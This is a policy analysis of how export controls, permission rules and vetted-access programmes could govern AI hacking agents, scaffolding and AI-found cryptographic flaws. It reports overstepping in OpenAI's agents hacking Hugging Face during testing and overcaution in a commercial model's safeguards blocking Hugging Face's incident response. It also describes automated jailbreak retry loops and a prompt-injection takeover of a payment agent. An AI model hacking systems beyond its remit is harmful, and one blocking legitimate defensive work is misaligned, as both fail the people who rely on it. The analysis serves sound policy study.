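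The AI Act sensibly combines a compute threshold with tests of capability. Training compute above 10^25 operations is a first indication that a model needs closer attention, and the tests then show what the model can do. A compute threshold causes less harm here than it would in 4E091, because a weak model that exceeds it needs more testing but not necessarily a licence.

Tests could also have helped in June. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's tests, Amazon's technique would have scored low on added capability, because weaker models could do the same work. Neither the 2013 definition nor the 10^26 threshold included such a comparison. But Anthropic drafted the proposal with other companies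 that sell AI models, so a government would want to set the scores itself.

The effort criterion needs adjusting for agents. Under the proposal, a jailbreak scores low if it takes skilled prompting and many retries. A person may give up after 20 attempts, but a simple loop can make 1,000 unattended. If a technique works once in 200 attempts, that loop would succeed about five times. Testers should measure effort with an automated scaffold, and count the cost of the attempts and the chance that the developer notices them.

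Tests can't cover scaffolding that hasn't been written yet. The developer of a hosted model can repeat the tests when a better framework appears, then tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer that plans to publish weights has to leave a margin for later improvements in scaffolding, because the test results may change when it can no longer restrict or withdraw the model.

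## Whether a rule on agent frameworks and tool integrations can be written

No government appears to require a licence to export agent frameworks or tool integrations in general. The bills and guidelines that mention agents mostly concern the organisations that run them. Export-control entry 4D004, on intrusion-software platforms, already covers some agents built for hacking. It is hard to write a much broader rule without also covering ordinary programming tools.

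### What lawmakers have proposed

In September 2026 two members of the US Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during testing. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, says that the US standards agency, NIST, would write standards for finding every agent on an organisation's network, verifying who built it and cutting off its access. Sabin's *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (2026) reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them.

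Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, released in June, covers agents that act for consumers on large online platforms. According to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission and keep records of what their agents do. The user's permission would have to be limited in scope and revocable, and an agent could not pass its authority to anyone else without the user's express consent. These rules are sensible for an agent that shops or manages an account, but someone running an agent to break into networks would not register it.

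The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the law's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to agents. A model's ability to use tools can help bring it under the stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", but those rules apply to the model's provider.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) argues that the law leaves a gap because whoever builds the scaffolding does not clearly fit any of its roles, such as provider, deployer or importer. The gap is probably small for a company that sells a finished agent, because the Commission treats an agent as an AI system and the company looks like its provider. It is larger for a programmer who publishes scaffolding without a model.

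Singapore released a model governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, according to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026). In May, China issued guidelines that encourage companies to build agents. According to a translation by the newsletter Sinocism, the guidelines call for research on agent frameworks and for standards on how agents connect to software tools. They also ask developers to build tools that can detect and block an agent's non-compliant behaviour.

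The Chinese guidelines define agents as systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", in the English version from Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Such a broad definition does little harm in a document that promotes agents and sets standards for them, but it would do much more if every product it covered needed an export licence.

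### Four possible definitions

The following definitions are illustrations. Nobody has proposed them in this form.

- **Function:** software that lets an AI model carry out a task in successive steps by using tools.
- **Purpose:** software whose makers specially designed or adapted it to create, direct or deliver intrusion software, whether a person or a model is in charge. This is today's 4D004 applied to agents.
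- **Measured capability:** any combination of model and scaffolding that scores above a set level on a government hacking test.
- **Known end use:** any agent software, if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use it against a computer system without the owner's authorisation. The wording comes from the condition on misuse in the US licence exception ACE.

The table shows how each definition applies to six items, assuming that each is unpublished software that a foreign customer will download and connect to a model, and that the rule should cover only the last two. Whether it should cover the penetration-testing agent is debatable, since banks buy such products to test their own networks, but an exception like ACE could allow most of those sales without a licence.

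| Item | Function | Purpose | Measured capability | Known end use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundred-line agent loop | Wrongly caught | Left alone | Wrongly caught with a strong model | Left alone |
| General coding agent | Wrongly caught | Left alone | Wrongly caught with a strong model | Left alone |
| Connector giving command-line access | May be wrongly caught | Left alone | Has no score of its own | Left alone |
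| Automatic patching system | Wrongly caught | May be wrongly caught | May be wrongly caught | Left alone |
| Autonomous penetration-testing agent | Caught | Caught if built to launch exploits, otherwise wrongly missed | Wrongly missed with a weak model | Wrongly missed if the buyer hides its plans |
| Spyware operator's console with a model inside | Wrongly missed if the model only sorts data | Caught | Probably wrongly missed | Caught |

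The function definition works worst, because it covers nearly every agent on the market but can miss the spyware console. For example, the console's model might read the messages that the spyware has stolen and suggest which of a dissident's friends to watch next. The definition would not apply to this model, because the police officer at the console takes all the steps and uses the tools.

The capability definition does not cover the console either, but for a different reason. A spyware company supplies the exploits, so the model only has to summarise text. A model that failed every hacking test could still make the product much more useful to a secret police force with thousands of intercepted messages to read.

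A bare agent loop can exceed a performance limit if the model is good enough. Suppose the limit were 16 steps of the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22, so a customer could put the same hundred lines of code over the limit by switching from Opus to Mythos.

Automatic patching is hard to classify under either the purpose or the capability definition, because a patching system may write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Under 4D004, whether the system is controlled could depend on the flaw. The file name used to attack the upload feature defeated no protection, so it was probably not intrusion software. An exploit that gets around memory randomisation probably is, and the system that wrote it might then count as software for "generation". The system's maker can't know in advance which kinds of flaw it will find. The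 2017 exemption for updates would not resolve this uncertainty, because it covers only software limited to providing updates.

A capability test that scored the ability to find flaws would more directly cover systems that patch software. The June 2026 order against Anthropic arose from that kind of work. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs called it "a routine task" in SecureWorld's *Mythos 5 Export Ban Signals New Rules for AI Vulnerability Tools* (2026).

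Whether 4D004 covers the penetration-testing agent depends on how the agent breaks in. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the entry covers testing tools specially designed to launch exploits or other malware that meets the definition of intrusion software. It does not cover port scanners, which look for open connections on a network, or vulnerability scanners that find flaws without exploiting them. An agent designed to try stolen passwords and look for badly configured accounts might take over all of a company's systems without producing any intrusion software. The function definition would cover that agent, but only because it covers almost everything.

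The end-use definition classifies the first four rows correctly, and it covers the spyware console because the owner of a bugged phone has not agreed to the bugging. It would also cover the sale of a general coding agent to a known criminal, which cannot be distinguished from a sale to a bank using any of the table's other columns. However, the definition depends on what the exporter knows, and a buyer who presents himself as a security consultant may give the exporter no reason for suspicion.

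### Open-source frameworks

The US exclusion for published software weakens all four definitions. If a function rule kept this exclusion, a company would need a licence to send its private hundred-line loop to a foreign office, but it could send a far more capable public framework without one. It could also avoid the requirement by publishing the loop.

The main effect of removing the exclusion would be to stop Americans from contributing to the popular frameworks. Programmers in many countries already have copies, which an American rule could not recall. Foreign programmers could keep developing the frameworks, in China's case with official encouragement.

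Published software also includes agents built for hacking. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes an "explosion" of autonomous penetration-testing agents released in 2024 and 2025. It also reports that someone used open-source scaffolding to hack Thailand's finance ministry autonomously. A control that exempts published software would not have covered that scaffolding.

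Happe and colleagues point out, however, that defenders need to understand and audit what such agents do, and that open code makes this easier. Open code also shows attackers which safeguards to remove, but keeping it closed protects those safeguards less than it used to, because language models can now help people reconstruct source code from a compiled program.

### What "specially designed" would mean for scaffolding

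Defining a product by its purpose works well when the product has one function. Scaffolding often consists of a general loop, a file of instructions and a set of tools, and the instructions may be the only part that shows what the product is for. The same loop can repair a website or attack it, depending on the instructions.

A seller could take advantage of this by shipping the parts separately. The general framework would not be specially designed for intrusion, and the attack tools might be free downloads. Instructions that explain how to write exploits that get past a particular protection may contain the same know-how as an unpublished research paper, so entry 4E001.c could apply to them. But if the instructions only tell the model to break into a network and keep trying, they contain no know-how worth controlling, and they might still be sufficient with a strong enough model.

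The model can also write the missing tools after the framework is exported. In its FAQs, the Bureau of Industry and Security considers a penetration tester who creates software "on the fly" on a foreign client's machines. It concludes that running programs there does not necessarily involve an export. An agent could write software in the same way, so a company could export a plain loop and have the model produce the controlled parts abroad.

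SIPRI suggests classifying AI models by looking for signs of purpose at each stage of development, such as the goals the developers set and how they prepared the training data. Licensing officers could do something similar with scaffolding by asking whether the product comes with exploits, whether it evades antivirus programs, what kinds of targets its makers tested it on and what they promise in the sales brochure. Several of these signs together would be good evidence of an offensive product.

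This would help most with commercial sales, because a vendor has to tell customers what they are buying, and less with a framework that a programmer quietly modified for one client. States also apply the "specially designed" test with differing strictness, so an agent could need a licence in one country and be exempt in another. Published guidance with worked examples would reduce these differences.

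### Capability that changes with the model

An exporter cannot know how capable a framework will be, because the customer can later connect it to a better model. Happe and colleagues give the example of cochise, a research prototype for penetration testing, whose reported success rates were 16 to 25 times higher with the models that appeared from around November 2025. Test results used to grant a licence that October would have greatly understated the framework's capability by the end of the year.

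Scaffolding can change the result just as much. Riegler and colleagues tested a model with only 1.2 billion parameters on a program containing nine planted flaws. They gave the model hand-written rules for spotting suspicious code, prepared exploits and a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. The full system found all nine flaws. Without the hand-made parts, the model could not make the program crash at any of the flaws, and it identified the correct line of code for only two. Most of the system's success evidently came from the scaffolding, though researchers may find it easier to prepare for flaws they planted themselves.

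The study also discusses AgentFlow, which automatically searches for better scaffolding. It ran for seven days on 192 AI chips and used an open-weight model to find ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser, all of which the browser's maker confirmed. A regulator that had tested the model in a simple loop might have seriously underestimated what someone with that much equipment could do with it.

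These results support testing the model and scaffolding together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 10 frameworks and 20 models, a regulator would have to test 200 combinations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that agent frameworks "change by the quarter". If each framework had four versions a year, the total would rise to 800, and every new model would add 40 more.

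Riegler and colleagues would require testing by whoever controls the system, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do. That works for a company selling an agent with a fixed model, because the company can repeat the tests before changing the model. It is unfair to the developer of a general framework, who does not choose the model and may never learn which models people use. A capability rule would therefore be easier to apply to finished products than to frameworks.

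### How cheaply programmers can rewrite software

AI coding agents reduce the work of translating a program from one programming language into another. If a controlled framework had 50,000 lines of code, and an engineer supervising an agent could translate and check 5,000 a day, a complete copy would take ten working days.

AI models' ability to rewrite code matters most for a rule that names particular frameworks or identifies them by their code. Anyone who could read a controlled framework could have a model produce a version in another language, and officials would have to decide whether the copy was the same item. A definition based on function or purpose would still cover the copy, but someone would have to notice it before officials could enforce the rule.

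A private framework would be harder to replace, because a foreign buyer who was denied it would have only its documentation and perhaps a demonstration to work from. The buyer could still easily write a basic loop, but would need to experiment more to reproduce the arrangement of helper agents and checks that gives an elaborate framework its advantage. An AI model could do much of that experimenting too.

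Spyware vendors are less threatened by how easily code can be rewritten, because their customers pay for working exploits, servers that hide who is watching, and staff who help when an infection fails. A government could have an AI model copy a vendor's console in a week, but it would still lack the exploits and servers the console needs. A control on complete offensive products would therefore be harder to avoid than a control on the agent loops inside them.

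### Tool integrations and the permissions behind them

A connector that gives an agent command-line access may be only a few lines of code that pass a command to the computer and return the result. In the upload-flaw example, the connector reaches a spare copy of the server, so a mistake there does almost no harm. If the company gave the same connector an administrator's password for the live server, the agent could delete every customer's files.

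A connector's code is the same whatever permissions it runs with. An export licence depends on what an item is when it leaves the country, but the customer sets the permissions afterwards. Adding command-line connectors to the control list would burden thousands of harmless programs without identifying the dangerous ones. A connector built for one specialised purpose, such as controlling infected phones, could be an exception, but entry 4D004 would probably cover it already.

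Rules on permissions make more sense for the organisation that runs the agent. It can limit each agent to the files and commands it needs, record what the agent does and cut off its access when something goes wrong. The Stop Rogue AI Act and Warner's draft both take roughly this approach. An official raises similar concerns in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), blaming agents' autonomy and "elevated permissions" for risks such as privacy leaks and unauthorised actions.

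A rule could require framework makers to supply basic controls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares what frameworks provide and finds that the organisation using them has to build the rest. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, for example, comes with a permission system and ways to limit what an agent can do, but its users have to add their own record of where data came from and limits on the powers one agent passes to another.

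Such limits are most clearly needed when an attacker takes over an agent that someone else runs. An agent may read a document containing hidden instructions, act on them and store them in its memory, where they can affect later tasks. The attacker gains little if the agent can only read public web pages, but the same document could cause large financial losses if the agent can also send money.

Suppose thieves use such a document to take over an agent that a cryptocurrency exchange runs to handle payments. An export control on agents would not stop them, because they do not need to obtain an agent from anyone.

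Tighter permissions could limit the loss. If the exchange lets the agent send no more than $10,000 a day without a person's approval, the thieves can use the agent to steal only that much each day until someone notices.

Permission rules have the opposite weakness. They protect organisations that want to control their agents, but an attacker can give his own agent any permission he likes. Requiring a person to approve each action does not solve this. Happe and colleagues call human approval a safety measure rather than a security measure, because it helps well-meaning users avoid accidents but a criminal can approve every step of an attack.

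### The case for a narrow control

A control limited to agents built for breaking into computers would avoid most of the mistakes in the table. Governments also have a better reason to control these agents than they had to control older hacking tools. Happe and colleagues compare the agents with Metasploit, which made exploits available to many more people but offered a fixed selection and left the operator to choose the targets. An autonomous agent can choose its own next step, and its user needs less skill.

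AI agents could change the spyware trade. FinFisher's customers needed training and technical support, which limited how many operations a badly staffed security service could run. An agent that could plan an intrusion, carry it out and sort the stolen data would remove much of that limit. Its vendor would also need to send fewer trainers and consultants abroad, so licensing officers would be less likely to notice the sale through those services.

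As a first step, the Bureau of Industry and Security could state in its FAQs that the existing entry, 4D004, still covers software specially designed to direct intrusion software even when an AI model makes the decisions. This would not require a new agreement among the Wassenaar members. License Exception ACE and the separate encryption entries would continue to apply as they do to other testing tools.

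Guidance alone could not extend 4D004 to agents that break in with stolen passwords and never use intrusion software. A new entry could cover them with wording such as this:

> Software specially designed or modified to direct an AI model in gaining access to computer systems, except software that (a) operates only on systems for which it has verified the owner's authorisation, or (b) runs exploits only in an isolated copy of a system in order to test a repair.

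The second exception would exempt most automatic patching systems, even though they write exploits. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) proposes a related division, which would confine offensive agents to audited test environments and use them to train defensive agents that developers could release freely. But a defensive agent may also need to run an exploit to check its own repair, so the wording above depends on where the exploit runs, not on whether the agent can write one.

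The exception for verified authorisation would favour testing products with a built-in check that the customer is authorised to test the target. For a public website, the product could require the customer to place a code on the site before the test began. Checking who owns machines inside a private network would be harder, and a skilled buyer might remove the check. Officials could reasonably deny this exception to products sold as source code, which buyers can easily change.

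The entry would work better if it also covered agents that need human approval, even though autonomy is what makes agents new. If it covered only agents that act without approval, a seller could escape the control by adding a button for the operator to click before each step.

Even a well-written entry would leave large gaps. It would not apply to published agents, including the kind used against the Thai ministry. It would not normally apply to hosted agents either, because the Bureau's regulations do not control services. Amazon already sells autonomous penetration testing as a service. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, notes that the Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let the Bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. Without such a change, a vendor could run the agent on domestic servers and sell access to foreign customers.

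The entry would also miss attackers who use general products. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used an ordinary coding agent and mostly open-source tools, so it would not have needed any item that requires an export license. Happe and colleagues find that attackers still use language models mainly to speed up familiar work such as writing malware and deceptive emails, and general products are good enough for that.

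A narrow control would therefore apply mainly to companies that sell complete, private hacking agents to foreign governments and their contractors. Those sales are a small part of the misuse of AI agents, but they are close to the trade that the Wassenaar members set out to control in 2013. The sellers can be identified, sign contracts and have something to lose if they export without a licence. The control would be worth having if it gave officials a chance to stop some of those sales and put almost no burden on other programmers. A rule on frameworks in general would burden those programmers heavily and give officials little chance of stopping the sales.

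## Controlling users and uses while keeping access for defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI withhold much of their models' hacking ability from ordinary users and offer it to security professionals who pass checks. This vetting can distinguish a hired tester from a thief who types the same request, which a rule on frameworks or tools could not. However, it leaves two companies to judge who counts as a defender, and the people they turn down have little recourse.

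### How Anthropic decides who gets Mythos

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same model with different safeguards, like the pair covered by the June order. Anyone can buy Fable, which blocks dangerous requests about hacking and biology, but only approved customers can get Mythos. The two cost the same, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

In April, Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to about 50 organisations under a scheme called Project Glasswing, and in June it announced about 150 more, as Tolomia reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026). By then, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The new members came from 15 countries, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. When the US government began to relax its June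 export order, it cleared over 100 American organisations for Mythos 5, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many customers its current programme has admitted.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a broader programme with three tiers. The table follows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

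| Tier | Main work it permits | Who can apply | Target review time | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | Two days | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations only | Two weeks, currently longer | 75 |
| Specialized Access | High-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations only | None | 25 |

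An individual applicant must show a passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs one proof of its standing, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without such proof must be at least a year old, have at least two certified testers, and supply a client reference or a redacted contract or report from the past 12 months.

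Anthropic keeps records of what most participants do to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access if it sees a policy breach. The officials who licensed Hacking Team's exports had no comparable view of how the company's customers used the spyware.

Anthropic tested the tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated hacking operations five times each. Without approval, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*). With Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the model completed the other four. Defense Access therefore seems to add little ability to carry out a long attack. The test did not measure how often the safeguards interrupt honest work, because every task was offensive.

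The engineer with the upload flaw could probably use an ordinary Claude model to search the company's own code, which Anthropic permits. But the safeguards might block the agent when it tried to confirm the flaw by uploading a malicious file to the spare server. Defense Access should cover that step, but the engineer would have to apply and wait.

### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak, with two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue reduces refusals on two GPT-6 models but keeps the standard safeguards on Astra, the model family that broke into the UK's hardest test network. Customers need Red to use an Astra model that refuses less, and separate approval to use the specialised GPT-6 Cyber model.

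Individuals go through a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Someone who steals an approved user's password cannot get in without the device.

An earlier description of the programme, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, lists identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" among the factors in access decisions. The last factor probably favours large companies and well-known researchers over newcomers with the same skills.

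### A company's approval and a licence exception

The US licence exception for security tools, ACE, also depends on who receives a capability and what they will use it for. But exporters can apply ACE without prior approval, and most private customers are acceptable under it by default, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI start by blocking everyone.

| | ACE | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The exporter, who risks penalties for a mistake | Anthropic, working with the US government on Specialized Access | OpenAI |
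| Criteria | Set out in regulations | Detailed and public, but meeting them does not guarantee approval | Security requirements are detailed, approval factors are broad |
| After a "no" | The exporter can apply for a licence and appeal a refusal within the Commerce Department | The applicant can reapply after seven days | Some applicants can try again; support staff cannot override the decision or explain the checks |
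| Who is left out | Most government bodies in restricted countries, many private companies in some of them, and anyone in an embargoed country | Individuals who need more than Defense Access, and customers in places Anthropic does not serve | People under 18, those in unsupported regions, and individuals without a suitable plan and key |

Companies can normally choose their customers, but the lack of an appeal matters here because only a few sell models this capable. The Atlantic Council also notes that after lifting its June order, the US government went back to letting companies decide which customers present a national security risk. A refusal from Anthropic or OpenAI can therefore have much the same effect as a refused export licence, without the procedures that a licensing office has to follow.

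Anthropic's rules restrict independent researchers most. Grant Willcox, the student who wrote exploits to test Microsoft's EMET, would have needed Red Team Access to develop them, and Anthropic doesn't offer that access to individuals. His university could have applied, but it would have struggled to present a dissertation as the work of an in-house testing team. A one-person testing company could qualify if it had an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. Otherwise, it would need a second certified tester.

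A foreign organisation, such as a French electricity company testing its own grid, would have to explain any high-risk tests it wanted to run with Mythos in a review involving the US government. An American seller could send the same company a conventional testing suite under ACE without informing any government.

Open-source maintainers, who look after software that anyone can use and change, have a better chance of getting access. Anthropic lets them apply for Defense Access as individuals and promised in *Expanding Project Glasswing* to prioritize those responsible for critical programs.

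### Defenders who were blocked in 2026

The clearest case of safeguards hindering a defender is Hugging Face's. After OpenAI's agents hacked the company, it tried to use a leading commercial model to respond, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines to investigate the attack. Brian Williamson, a consultant whose clients have included telecoms and technology companies, described the case in a CEPA article arguing against restrictions on defenders.

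The safeguards interfered while Hugging Face was dealing with a real intrusion, whereas the 2015 cases of withheld research involved a contest and a dissertation. One incident is not enough to tell how often safeguards hinder defenders. Vetted access would probably have helped Hugging Face only if it had enrolled beforehand, because even a two-day review is too slow during an attack. Developers could offer emergency access to any organisation that can prove it controls the affected systems, then complete the other checks afterwards.

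Defenders can also fail the checks for no apparent reason. In a forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported passing OpenAI's identity check and still being refused. The researcher added that Anthropic had approved them instantly and that support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. The complaint is unverified, but OpenAI has acknowledged a related failure. It found a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

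Safeguards and rising costs had confused European companies by July, according to *AI cyber tools’ exploding costs and guardrails leave European companies ‘bewildered’* (2026) from RUSI, a British defence think tank. Mythos 5.2's list price is $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a search that used 50 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens would cost $600. A volunteer project that ran this search every week would spend about $31,000 a year.

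Security requirements add work too. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access. Programs use these keys as passwords to connect to a model. A bank can assign someone to change how its nightly agent logs in, but a maintainer who works on a program at weekends may decide that the change isn't worth the trouble.

### Borrowing customer checks from spyware policy

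The Atlantic Council wants sellers to check who is behind an account. It cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military. The sales were apparently legal, because the list mainly restricts the Defense Department's purchases and export law did not bar AI sales to the subsidiaries.

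Spyware vendors used foreign subsidiaries in much the same way, so the Atlantic Council would require AI resellers and business customers to disclose their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them.

These checks would be reasonable for customers who want help with attacks but excessive for everyone else. A spyware vendor has few customers and signs a large contract with each, whereas an AI developer may have millions of users who each pay a small monthly fee. A developer could require ownership records for Red Team Access but not for Defense Access.

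The obvious weakness of user controls is false identities. In a letter to a US Senate committee, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude in order to train a rival model on its output, a practice called distillation. Each account averaged about 1,160 exchanges, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer.

Requiring photo ID and selfies would make 25,000 fake accounts much more expensive to create. It would do less to stop an intelligence service that wanted one good account for hacking, because the service could register a genuine company, wait a year and hire two certified testers. Developers would be more likely to notice such an applicant if they compared records. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information about distillation attempts, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat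 Model Copying in China* (2026), and they could do the same with suspicious applicants. They would then need a way to correct mistakes, or one company's error could shut a researcher out of all three.

An approved customer might also resell access. OpenAI bans resale and does not let customers use trusted access to serve clients. Anthropic lets a security firm use its access for client work if the firm gets separate approval and the clients never prompt the model or see its raw output. These limits make leaks less likely, but they prevent small firms from building many kinds of security product on the models.

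Monitoring creates a privacy problem. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes specialists accepting closer surveillance in return for fewer filters. A penetration tester's conversations with a model may include a map of the client's network and a list of unrepaired flaws. A developer that stores such conversations from thousands of customers becomes an attractive target for attackers. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud systems they control, which would reduce that risk.

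Customer checks don't apply to open weights, so an attacker can download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did. Williamson argues that governments should assume sophisticated attackers will eventually have capable models. OpenAI also acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Vetting can still give defenders a head start. In an August letter, OpenAI, Anthropic and other signatories urged organisations to use "the defenders' window" before AI-assisted attacks became more common, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). If open-weight models trail by six months, a two-week review would take up about 8% of that window.

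### When the model finds the flaw

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use, so Anthropic could publish them without endangering anyone.

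Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI then separately found more sensitive weaknesses, in cryptography that does protect the internet, and both companies told the US government. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked them to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, noted that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied this. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

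Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement on 5 December that did not mention a pause. They said they had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, had argued the day before that caution about publishing a discovery should not become a reason to slow research (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She supported giving defenders time to respond, but doubted that anyone could confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the article in their statement. Both companies have an interest in continuing the research, and Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption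 products. The NSA also has an interest, because it both breaks codes and protects American systems.

The disagreement depends largely on how far behind other researchers are. If they need another two years, a pause could give organisations time to replace the vulnerable cryptography before anyone can attack it. If they need only two months, it would mostly keep defenders from learning how serious the problem is. Stronger security at the companies would address the fear of theft in either case.

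The secrecy may harm defenders less than it seems to. The weaknesses do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, so an organisation can protect itself by switching to them without knowing which older algorithm is weak. But few organisations can replace everything at once. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their switch in the first half of 2027 and know which systems to change first. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that the companies named no algorithm, so everyone else has to guess where to start.

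A disclosure exemption modelled on the 2017 Wassenaar one would be too narrow for such a discovery, because it covers sharing only with those responsible for the repair. That works for a flaw in a router with one manufacturer, but a weakness in a cipher's mathematics may require action from standards bodies, thousands of software companies and anyone with old equipment. The exemption should therefore let a standards body receive the details and pass on what users need to set priorities.

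It should also cover people who check whether the discovery is real. Anyone can test a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a subtler result, such as the one on AES, may need human experts even if it comes with a computer-checked proof, because someone has to confirm that the proof is about the right claim. *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (Schneier, 2026) mentions a new Cryptography Incident Review Group that will examine results from AI systems. Its members may not be responsible for fixing anything, so the Wassenaar wording might not cover them.

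The 2017 drafters also had no reason to consider how a finding reaches the person who reports it. If a researcher in Brazil uses a model on an American server to examine a German company's controller, the model's explanation of an exploit crosses a border before she has reported anything, and she is not the person who will repair the controller. An exemption that begins with her report would not cover that explanation. It should do so, provided that she is authorised to test the controller and intends to disclose the flaw.

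Case-by-case permission would not work at the rate models find flaws. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that a licence application takes 29.6 minutes to fill in, so completing one for each of the 10,000 serious flaws from Project Glasswing would have taken about 4,900 hours.

Outside cryptographers also need access to the models. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards could block an academic who is testing a cipher to strengthen it. OpenAI's earlier rules listed cryptographic research as permitted work for approved users. Anthropic's descriptions of its three tiers do not mention such research, so a cryptographer cannot tell from them which tier to request.

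The government may sometimes have good reason to delay disclosure, but it should have to follow a published procedure. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He approves of this work, though he compares it to "a secret regulatory regime". A disclosure rule could let an agency request a delay of, say, 90 days, and require a named official to give written reasons for any extension. During the delay, the developer should still be able to consult independent reviewers and the standards body, since they need that time to prepare a replacement.
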